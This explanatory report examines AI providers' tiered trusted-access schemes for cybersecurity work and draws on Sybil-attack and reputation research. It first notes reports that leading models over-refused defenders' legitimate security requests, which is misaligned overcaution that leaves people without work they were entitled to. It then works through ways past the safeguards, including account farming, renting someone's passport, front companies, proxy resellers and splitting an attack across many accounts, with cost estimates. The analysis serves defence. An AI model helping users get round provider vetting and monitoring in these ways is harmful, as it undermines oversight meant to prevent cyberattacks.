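# Can tiered user trust for AI model access resist reputation gaming and Sybil attacks?

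## How tiered access to AI models works

Under tiered access, the provider of an AI model loosens the model's safeguards for users it has reason to trust. These safeguards are the refusals trained into the model, plus the classifiers and monitoring that block or flag harmful use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run tiered schemes built mainly for cybersecurity work. Other users get the generally available models with standard safeguards.

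Security work creates a need for tiered access because a request can be dual-use, meaning that it serves a defender and an attacker equally well. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and find flaws to fix. A tester might, for example, ask a model for code that exploits a known flaw, to check whether a client's server is still vulnerable. A criminal who wants to rob that client can type the same words. A provider that judges only the text has to help both people or refuse both.

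For much of 2026, providers leaned towards refusing. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI said the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general models that year, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could get in the way of harmless users.

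Developers can instead decide access by who the user is. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models could do towards verifying who could use the most sensitive capabilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed checks. At that point Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. By December both companies ran tiered programmes with an entry tier that a private individual can join.

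*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published by OpenAI in May 2026, compares how GPT-5.5 responded to the same request at two levels of access. The request was for a working demonstration, with documentation, of an attack on a publicly known flaw. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either stopped with a notice of possible cybersecurity risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. On a vetted account, it built the demonstration and a test server to run it against. When OpenAI then asked for the attack to be carried out on a live target, GPT-5.5 refused on the vetted account too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for a smaller group, complied.

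### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic used to offer verified security professionals a single level of loosened access. Since October 6, 2026, it has divided that access into three tiers, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
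| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show an original government photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords its software uses to call the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the tier requires phishing-resistant sign-in methods and no longer allows long-lived keys. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of these requirements by keeping a workspace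 inactive until its settings comply.

Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that they do offensive security work for a living. An in-house team must show that its employer has a security programme, using either a current certificate under a recognised security standard or a paid bug bounty (a standing offer of rewards for reported flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also identify itself and its leader, give its rough size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must demonstrate its skill with professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

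A testing firm has a shorter list and needs only one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of the international forum for incident response teams, or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at an independent source, and usually does not count a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

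The routes are uneven because one credited vulnerability can substitute for everything a smaller firm has to assemble. All Red Team applicants must still attest to a longer set of controls, including company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices and staff background checks, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for items such as background checks.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. An organisation does not qualify just because it runs critical infrastructure.

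Every administrator counts towards an organisation's seat cap, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Everyone enrolled must also accept data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. However, organisations that already hold a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally with no retention. Anthropic therefore keeps the least record of what some of its least restricted users do.

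Some conduct stays off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The programme adjusts only cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology gets the same refusals as anyone else. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own work. A firm that wants to use the models for customers needs a separate approval, under which either its own staff operate the model or customers use a defensive product that does not let them direct it. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

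### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme began in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now mostly called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI split it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models and is the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that a few have Red access as an exception.

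To get Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret can't be copied off it. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process, in which an outside firm verifies the business if OpenAI requests it, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability. Red and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model announced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5, 2026, each require separate approval.

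What each tier opens depends on the model, as OpenAI's help page lays out:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the Blue user belongs to a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
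| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. The obvious possible reason is the model's power. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given suitable tools, to discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. But the older GPT-6 Astra has the same rating and a slightly milder rule, so the rating cannot be the whole explanation. The newer model also resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals) less well than before, and OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. OpenAI may have made the rule stricter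 because the newer model is both more powerful and easier to jailbreak, though this is an inference. The rule may change, since OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue.

OpenAI's own tests give an idea of how much each tier adds. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Blue, the entry tier, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and from 8% to 66% on simulated attacks on a defender's systems. Blue made little difference on a harder set of requests, which included chained exploits and login bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red completed 95.0%. Someone who only needs working exploits for individual flaws therefore gets most of the benefit from Blue, but someone planning a full intrusion has reason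 to seek Red.

Daybreak is for internal work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI forbids resale, proxying and any use on behalf of outside customers. However, it also extends access through partners, and in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) it expanded a programme that builds the models into security vendors' products and services. Since December 1, eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service have also been able to use GPT-6 Cyber on that service through Daybreak Red, though they still need OpenAI's approval (OpenAI, 2026).

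### Where the trust comes from

A provider can base its trust in a user on credentials, account history and vouching. A credential is evidence that someone outside the platform has issued, such as a passport, a company registration or a professional certificate. Account history is what the provider has recorded about an account, including its age, what it has paid and whether its requests have triggered alerts. Trust inferred from an account's past behaviour, or from what others say about it, is called reputation. Vouching lets people the provider has not checked gain trust through an organisation that it has checked.

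Both programmes rely mainly on credentials, and neither company's published rules include promotion for good usage. An organisation with Anthropic's Defense Access that wants Red Team Access must apply for it and submit the evidence required for that tier, which does not include a record of good use. At OpenAI, Blue approval does not include Red. The company bases its decisions on identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the security field as a whole. "Trust verification" is vague and could well include the account's history.

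Two complaints on OpenAI's user forum describe problems with verification, though each is one person's account. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals and asked them to reapply. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a user who had held approved access for more than a month, reapplied, and was found ineligible. Support staff could not restore the earlier result. If this account is accurate, the user's time with approved access did not count in the new application. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher passed the document check but still could not get access. The researcher suspected a bug, but OpenAI may also consider something besides the document. The post doesn't include enough information to tell.

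Most of the history that counts is built outside Anthropic. A business registration must be a year old, a bug bounty must have run for 12 months, and a vulnerability credit must be recent. Someone hoping to reach Red Team Access by slowly building a record would have to do so in company registers and vulnerability catalogues, where Anthropic cannot watch them but other people may.

Ordinary API accounts, which developers use to build on a model, are tiered differently. In 2025 OpenAI raised an account's limits automatically once its total payments reached a set amount and a set number of days had passed since the first payment. The higher limits allowed more use but did not loosen safeguards. For Daybreak, OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone cannot guarantee access. It has a separate verification process for ordinary API organisations, which requires a government-issued document,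 and organisations that fail keep their existing access.

Access depends more on employers vouching for their staff than the emphasis on passports suggests. Once Anthropic has approved a company, the company's own administrator decides which employees get access, by role or by workspace, and can add people later without a new application. For Red Team Access and Specialized Access, anyone added must belong to the team named in the application. On Anthropic's Team plan, which includes Defense Access only, approval covers every user automatically. At OpenAI, workspace owners choose which people get access, and API owners choose which projects get it. Both companies can therefore trust an employee because an administrator approved them. This is sensible, since an employer knows its staff better than a software company does, but it also makes control of an administrator's account, or the help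 of a dishonest administrator, as useful to an attacker as a passport.

### How trust falls

Moving down a tier depends much more on behaviour. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for particular users. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow, and the monitoring system uses more context when checking for abuse. OpenAI's access levels, from lowest to highest, are therefore flagged accounts, standard accounts, Blue and Red.

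When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may apply the stricter boundary, add monitoring, restrict the most dangerous capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access. This is reasonable for a defender whose honest work crossed the threshold, but an attacker may get the same invitation. Some of OpenAI's business customers serve many people through one account, and they can label each person's traffic so that a penalty applies only to the offender.

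Vetted users can also lose their tier or account after approval, which is called revocation. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, an individual user can lose access to Daybreak by switching off the required account security, and must then repeat the identity check with no guarantee of getting back in.

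All these penalties attach to an account or to a verified identity. A flagged user who can open a new ordinary account returns to the standard level, but a vetted user who loses a tier needs a new identity that will pass the checks. The same penalty can therefore be much more severe for a user whose account or identity is hard to replace.

### Three attacks, and what it means to resist them

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI does not assume that trusted users are safe. The system card describes users who combine individually permissible steps across several accounts into something harmful. It also lists compromised accounts and use beyond the approved scope as risks within trusted populations.

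**Account farming** is creating or acquiring accounts in bulk and keeping them in good standing for later use or sale. Someone might open 200 ordinary accounts with different email addresses and payment cards, use each one lightly for a month, and then spread an attack over them so that no single account shows the whole plan. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent users to gain access or influence that one user could not have. Farming is easiest with ordinary accounts, because each extra individual account in the vetted tiers requires another person's documents and, at OpenAI, another hardware key.

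**Building a record and then abusing it** needs only one account. A small testing firm could win Red Team Access by showing it has real clients, do honest work for eight months, and then spend a weekend writing exploits against a bank that never hired it. Its credentials were genuine, so checking the application would not have revealed a problem. Any defence has to come from monitoring during use and from what the firm stands to lose. Ordinary accounts have less of a record, perhaps some months of payments and harmless questions, so the abuser has less to lose.

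**Identity laundering** is getting access through an identity that passes the checks but hides the real user. The identity may be forged, stolen, rented or corporate. For example, a man whom OpenAI would turn away could pay a student to show her passport, pass the selfie check for Daybreak Blue, and hand over the account and its security key. A front company with a clean registration could hide the real user at a higher tier. A proxy reseller hides many customers by forwarding their requests to an AI provider through accounts it controls. Someone who steals a logged-in session can skip the checks.

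Attackers can easily combine these methods. An account farmer can collect rented identities, and a laundered account can behave well for months before its real user does anything harmful. The attacks still need different defences, because a stricter passport check makes vetted accounts more expensive to farm but doesn't stop a genuine firm that later starts misusing its access.

No scheme that admits thousands of people will exclude every bad one. Banks must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who their customers are, yet criminals still hold bank accounts. It is therefore reasonable to judge how well tiers resist these attacks by whether they make abuse difficult, rare and short-lived. Abuse is difficult if an attacker must spend a lot of money or time, or take a serious risk of exposure, to get each usable account. It is rare if few of the people who hold a tier misuse it,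 and short-lived if the provider notices and revokes access before the attacker has gained much. A scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if the man pays $2,000 for the student's passport and then uses the account undisturbed for a year, he has paid less than $6 a day.

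## What a new identity costs and how newcomers are treated

A ban is a weaker penalty when a replacement account is cheap. Researchers developed most of the theory behind this around 2001, for peer-to-peer networks and online forums. Prices in the fake-account market show how little a new identity costs in practice.

### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied systems in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. Users protect themselves by giving the same file or calculation to several strangers. If a user stores a file with five strangers and one is malicious, four good copies remain. This protection fails if the five strangers are one machine using five names.

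Douceur's model distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is a real participant, such as a computer and whoever controls it. An identity is a name that an entity presents, such as a cryptographic key, and it persists from one message to the next. Honest entities present one identity each, while dishonest ones may present many. One honest entity must decide which identities to accept, using only the messages it receives from the others. Douceur assumed unrealistically favorable network conditions, in which every message arrives and nobody can flood the system, so an attack that works in the model will also work under worse conditions.

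An honest entity can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other strangers. Douceur asked how much it could learn from the last two alone.

A test has to require something that one entity could not do alone. The honest entity might send each identity a different computational puzzle with a short time limit, assuming that two answers need two computers. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest computer the system wants to admit. An attacker with 50 times that computer's power can answer 50 puzzles in the same time and pass as 50 participants. In general, an attacker with ρ times the minimum resources gets ρ identities, so the test limits how many identities an attacker can have but doesn't reduce the number to one.

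Even that limit requires testing everyone at the same time. If applicants arrive one by one, an attacker can use the same computer to solve puzzles for one identity after another, indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep checking that each identity still holds the data it was given. But that test fills most of an honest participant's disk.

Vouching doesn't prevent Sybil attacks. If the honest entity accepts anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold q accepted identities can vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Douceur concluded that a system without an authority needs to have participants with nearly equal resources, test everyone simultaneously, and require each newcomer to be vouched for by more identities than there are dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

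OpenAI and Anthropic are central authorities over their own accounts, so Douceur's impossibility result does not apply to them directly. But the authority Douceur describes vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity, and a provider that opens an account for anyone with a working email address or phone number has not established this. It is testing applicants' resources one at a time, and Douceur showed that such a test sets no upper limit on the number of fake identities.

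A passport check comes much closer, because it relies on a government to tell people apart. Douceur warned about depending on an outside authority in this way. Some systems of his day told computers apart by their centrally allocated internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have made that method much less effective, even if the systems themselves stayed the same. Similarly, if a country made it easier to register a company, Anthropic's checks on testing firms would weaken even if Anthropic changed nothing.

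The vouching result is relevant to employers because one administrator's approval is enough to admit a colleague, so q is one. The provider has counted the organisation but not the people inside it, so a dishonest administrator can add users who don't exist. Anthropic's seat caps limit how many fake users an administrator can add in its upper tiers.

A resource test can also cost an attacker less than its designer intended if one resource supports several identities, a case that Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Identity Amortization*. Suppose a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents to set up. A designer who prices each account separately expects 100 accounts to cost $110, but an attacker can buy 20 numbers and pay $30 in total. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculated that per-account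 estimates overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the saving and costs an honest person with one account nothing. Similarly, a provider that lets one passport verify two accounts halves the attacker's passport cost per account.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Douceur asked how many identities one actor can hold at once. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) looked at people who use identities one after another. Dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again with a new one is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick cite a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups with new stories.

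In their model, members of a large population play a game in randomly matched pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell that player from a true newcomer.

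If names were permanent, a mild rule would keep almost everyone honest. Each player would cheat for one round against anybody who cheated in the last round, and otherwise cooperate. Cheating would then gain a player 1 point now and lose 2 in the next round, and newcomers could be trusted from the start. When players can change names freely, the rule fails because a cheater can return under a new name and be trusted as a newcomer.

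A harsher rule, under which everyone stops cooperating after a single act of cheating, works in theory even when new identities are free. But one malicious player or one mistyped key would end cooperation for everyone, so Friedman and Resnick looked for arrangements that survive occasional mistakes.

The arrangement they found is "paying your dues". When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats with some probability q. This makes starting over unpleasant enough to deter cheating, and the necessary q follows from a short calculation:

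- Cheating gains a player 1 point in the current round.
- The player is still in the game next round with probability 1 − α.
- A player who returns as a newcomer and meets a veteran loses 2 points when the veteran cheats. One who meets another newcomer misses the 1 point that a veteran would have taken. Since newcomers make up about α of the population, the average loss is 2 − α.
- Dues therefore deter cheating if q(1 − α)(2 − α) is at least 1.

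If a tenth of the players leave each round, q is about 0.58, so veterans have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time, although nearly all of those newcomers have done nothing wrong.

Each such encounter produces 1 point in total, when cooperation would have produced 2. The average payoff per player falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when a tenth of players leave each round and 0.89 when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to make an old name worth keeping, and moving points from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. Starting newcomers on low stakes wastes more, because the points they lose go to no one else.

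The loss looks small partly because the gain from cheating is small. If a tenth of participants leave each round, a single round of dues cannot deter cheating that gains more than 1.71 points, even if veterans cheat every newcomer. Deterring someone who values one working exploit as much as 50 rounds of honest use would require far heavier dues, which every honest newcomer would also face.

Friedman and Resnick show why an entry fee, the obvious alternative, fails when people differ in wealth. In their example, rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 points to stop a rich player from cheating and re-registering. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10 points to a poor player, who therefore stays away. An AI provider that relied on price would face the same problem, since a fee high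 enough to deter a ransomware gang would keep out a student.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to make identities free but impossible to replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person one certificate for a given community, and members distrust anyone without one. The certificate need not reveal who holds it. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks the applicant's real signature on the outside, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto a pseudonym that the intermediary never sees. With these certificates, members can trust newcomers again, and the mild one-round punishment is enough.

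Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that one person could collect several certificates under their scheme by using other people's true identities. They expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but cryptography cannot guarantee this. Other schemes avoid documents, such as the "pseudonym parties" that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) mentions, where people prove that they are separate persons by turning up. If all the parties are held at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests.

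A bad record follows its owner further under a certificate that covers every auction site than under one that covers a single site, but the broader certificate also links activities that the owner may have good reason to keep separate. If each AI company keeps its own ban list, someone banned by one arrives at the next as a newcomer.

### What accounts sell for

The prices below are all for ordinary accounts or the checks needed to open them, not for a vetted tier at an AI company.

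Many platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell the use of a number for that one message. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily for more than 500 platforms, using data from four large vendors at a time. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one.

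Prices also vary by platform. A verification cost 8 cents on average for Shopify, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon, compared with 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications and gives a typical price across the market of around 50 cents.

List prices understate the cost because some verifications fail. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since platforms block many of the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. At a 21% success rate and with no refunds, a 26-cent verification still costs only about $1.24 per working account.

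A phone number is only one part of an account, and the most careful evidence on finished accounts is older. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. They placed orders every two weeks, usually for 1,000 accounts, and used Twitter's internal records to see how the merchants had registered them. Prices ran from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and the merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. To get past Twitter's defences, the merchants used internet addresses in 164 countries, throwaway email accounts, and paid solvers for the puzzles meant to stop bots.

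Current asking prices in retail shops are much higher. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account-selling websites, found one shop offering new X accounts at $9 each. DomainTools did not buy any accounts, so some listings may be scams. The retail price of a single account is also not directly comparable to the unit price in a wholesale order of 1,000, and an attacker who needs hundreds has good reason to pay closer to the wholesale price.

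Both studies give some idea of what extra trust adds to the price:

| What the account has | Price without it | Price with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email address (Twitter, 2012–13) | 3.0 cents | 4.7 cents | Thomas and colleagues |
| Phone verification (Facebook, 2012–13) | 10 cents | 45 cents to $1.50 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Age (X, 2026) | $9 | $20 | DomainTools |

Thomas and colleagues also report that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times more than unverified ones, but that figure compares accounts on other services with Twitter accounts. Within Facebook, the prices in their table work out to a markup of 4.5 to 15 times. The Facebook prices are advertised rather than paid, because only Twitter gave the researchers permission to buy accounts.

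Identity checks raise account prices less than one might hope. A Chinese-language wholesaler in the DomainTools survey lists TikTok accounts that have passed real-name verification. The listing gives a shop price of about $3.20 per account, but it covers several types of account and it is unclear which type has that price. Still, it suggests that verified accounts can be cheap where someone can pass the check in bulk. A check that ties each account to a live face and an original document should cost more to defeat, although that depends on the supply of forged and rented identities.

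### What a ban costs the person banned

Suppose a provider bans abusers after an average of 20 harmful requests. If a replacement account needs only a 26-cent American phone verification, the ban adds about 1.3 cents to each request's cost. If the abuser has to pay another student $2,000 to show her passport, the ban adds $100 per request, even though the provider's detection is no better.

Banning accounts that are cheap to replace still has some effect if a provider bans enough of them at once. Twitter used the findings of Thomas and colleagues to suspend 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including unsold stock. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% arrived suspended. But the merchants could still register new accounts, and two weeks later only 54% of purchased accounts arrived suspended. Prices had not risen appreciably.

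When accounts are easy to replace, there is also a limit to how severe a penalty can be. A flagged user can escape OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary by opening a new account, so a determined abuser never has to accept worse treatment than a new user gets. A provider therefore has to set its standard safeguards as if each new user were someone it had already banned.

This helps to explain why security professionals met so many refusals on ordinary accounts in 2026. The refusals were their newcomer's dues. In Friedman and Resnick's game the dues end after one round, but an ordinary AI user has no published way to end them by behaving well and needs a credential instead. The vetted tiers therefore resemble the irreplaceable certificate more than the dues, except that the provider knows who the holder is.

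When an identity is hard to replace, penalties can also be gentler. One round of punishment was enough in the game with permanent names, and a provider that knows its users could similarly suspend someone for a month instead of banning them for life. Gentler penalties matter because providers make mistakes, and honest users are the least able to get around those mistakes. The Daybreak user whom OpenAI found ineligible after a technical fault could not honestly try again as somebody else, while an abuser could do so with a second rented passport.

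### What a waiting period buys

A provider could instead make new accounts wait, say for 30 days, before they get some privilege, much as OpenAI did with API usage limits in 2025.

The 30-day wait delays an attacker only once. Someone who uses up one account a day needs 30 accounts maturing at any time, and after the first month one becomes ready every day. At 26 cents each, those 30 accounts cost $7.80. The account merchants were already holding accounts before selling them. Thomas and colleagues found that the accounts they bought had been registered a median of 31 days before sale, and that one merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days.

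Waiting becomes more expensive if each account requires a monthly fee. If each of the 30 accounts needed a $20 subscription, the attacker would pay $600 a month to keep the same supply. However, most of the deterrent would come from the subscriptions rather than the wait, and $600 a month would be a minor expense for a gang that expects to extort a million dollars.

A provider can also watch accounts during this time, but it learns nothing from idle ones. Twitter caught only 8% of the dormant accounts that the researchers had bought. DomainTools recommends flagging accounts that sit idle for months and then suddenly become very active, which would force farmers to simulate ordinary use. A provider can also require activity directly. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which newcomers leave the lowest tier only after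 a minimum number of recorded interactions and with a sufficient reputation score. Farmers can easily automate harmless activity, though, so this requirement adds to their work without showing what an account's owner intends to do later.

Account age can even help an attacker if the provider treats it as evidence of good character. Thomas and colleagues explain that services disable new accounts on weak signs of misbehaviour but require much stronger signs before disabling old ones, to avoid harming legitimate users. People who buy aged accounts are paying partly for this leniency.

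Anthropic's requirement that some smaller testing firms have a year-old business registration works in the same way. A criminal who registers ten companies today will have ten that meet it in a year, and only Anthropic's other requirements could then exclude them. An honest tester who founded a firm last month may have to wait until it is a year old.

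## Peer-to-peer trust algorithms and fake identities

An account's age reveals little about its owner, so some systems rely on what users report about one another. File-sharing networks needed such reports in the early 2000s because they let anybody join. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) attributes their vulnerability to having no admission control and no trusted authority. Trust in such a network has to be based on reports from its own members, some of whom may be fake.

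The peer-to-peer research is the most precise work on how far vouching can be trusted when some participants are fake. It is relevant to AI access because OpenAI and Anthropic both let administrators vouch for colleagues, although the providers control admission and their users do not rate one another. The evidence comes from proofs, simulations and ordinary social network accounts, and none of it concerns vetted tiers.

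### How EigenTrust calculates trust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses malicious peers (network members) who answer almost any search with a decoy file. An attacker can produce unlimited decoys, so EigenTrust is designed to identify the peers who supply them.

Each peer first rates the peers it has downloaded from. Peer i's rating of peer j, written s_ij, is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. Eight good files and three bad ones give a rating of 5.

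The algorithm then sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total that peer i has given out:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to distribute. Without this step, a malicious peer could give an accomplice a rating of a million. The step also loses information, because a peer who has cheated i ten times gets zero, the same as a peer i has never met.

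Next, peer i collects ratings from the peers it trusts and weights each rating by how much it trusts the peer that gave it. It can then collect ratings from the peers they trust, and so on. Under certain conditions, every peer ends up with the same list of scores after enough rounds. A peer's score is the share of time a walker would spend there if it moved from peer to peer, choosing each next step in proportion to the current peer's ratings.

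Two peers who trust only each other would trap this walker. EigenTrust therefore uses a set of pre-trusted peers, P, such as the network's designers and first users. The full calculation is:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

Here t(k) is the list of scores after k rounds, and C is the table of normalised ratings. The ᵀ swaps C's rows and columns, so that each peer collects the trust others give it. The list p divides one unit of trust equally among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero. At each step, the walker follows a rating with probability 1 − a and jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. The calculation starts from p, and a peer who has rated nobody passes its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

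Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and warn against including any member of a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, but leave how to choose them to later research.

### Five peers, two of them fake

Suppose peers A, B and C are honest, while one attacker runs D and E. A splits its trust equally between B and C, and B splits its trust equally between A and C. C once got a good file from D, so it gives 40% of its trust to A, 40% to B and 20% to D. D and E give all their trust to each other.

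Without pre-trusted peers, everyone starts with a score of 20%. In the first round, A receives half of B's 20% and two fifths of C's, which makes 18%. D receives all of E's 20% and a fifth of C's, which makes 24%. C passes trust to D in every round, and the two fakes, D and E, pass none back, so they hold 71% of all trust after ten rounds and 98% after fifty.

If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the scores settle at the values in the third column below. The last column gives the scores before D created E, when D had rated nobody.

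| Peer | No pre-trusted peers, after 10 rounds | A pre-trusted | A pre-trusted, without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 9.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| B (honest) | 9.5% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| C (honest) | 10.2% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| D (fake) | 35.1% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| E (fake) | 35.8% | 8.3% | – |

A's score of 36.2% is the 20% that jumps to it directly plus 0.8 times the sum of half of B's 21.9% and two fifths of C's 23.3%.

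The fakes now have a combined score of 18.6%, all of which came through C's rating of D. Without that rating, their score would be zero. If the attacker added a hundred more fakes that trusted only one another and D, the combined score would still be 18.6%.

Even so, creating E more than doubled D's own score. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) studied this kind of loop in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*. They proved that when the walker always restarts from one trusted account, as it does here, an attacker does best by exchanging trust with a single fake account and rating no one else, and that adding more fakes brings no further gain.

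Their remedy redefines the score as the probability that a walker starting from the trusted account reaches D at least once before the next restart. Return visits no longer count, so D's score in the example is 18.6% with or without E. An attacker can still withhold its ratings of others, but Liu and colleagues found the benefit negligible.

### When malicious peers serve good files

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust against attackers in fairly small simulated networks, and report that their conclusions also held in larger ones. A peer looking for a file chose among those offering it with probability proportional to their trust scores, but had a 10% chance of trying a peer whose score was zero, so that newcomers could get started. Good peers served a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

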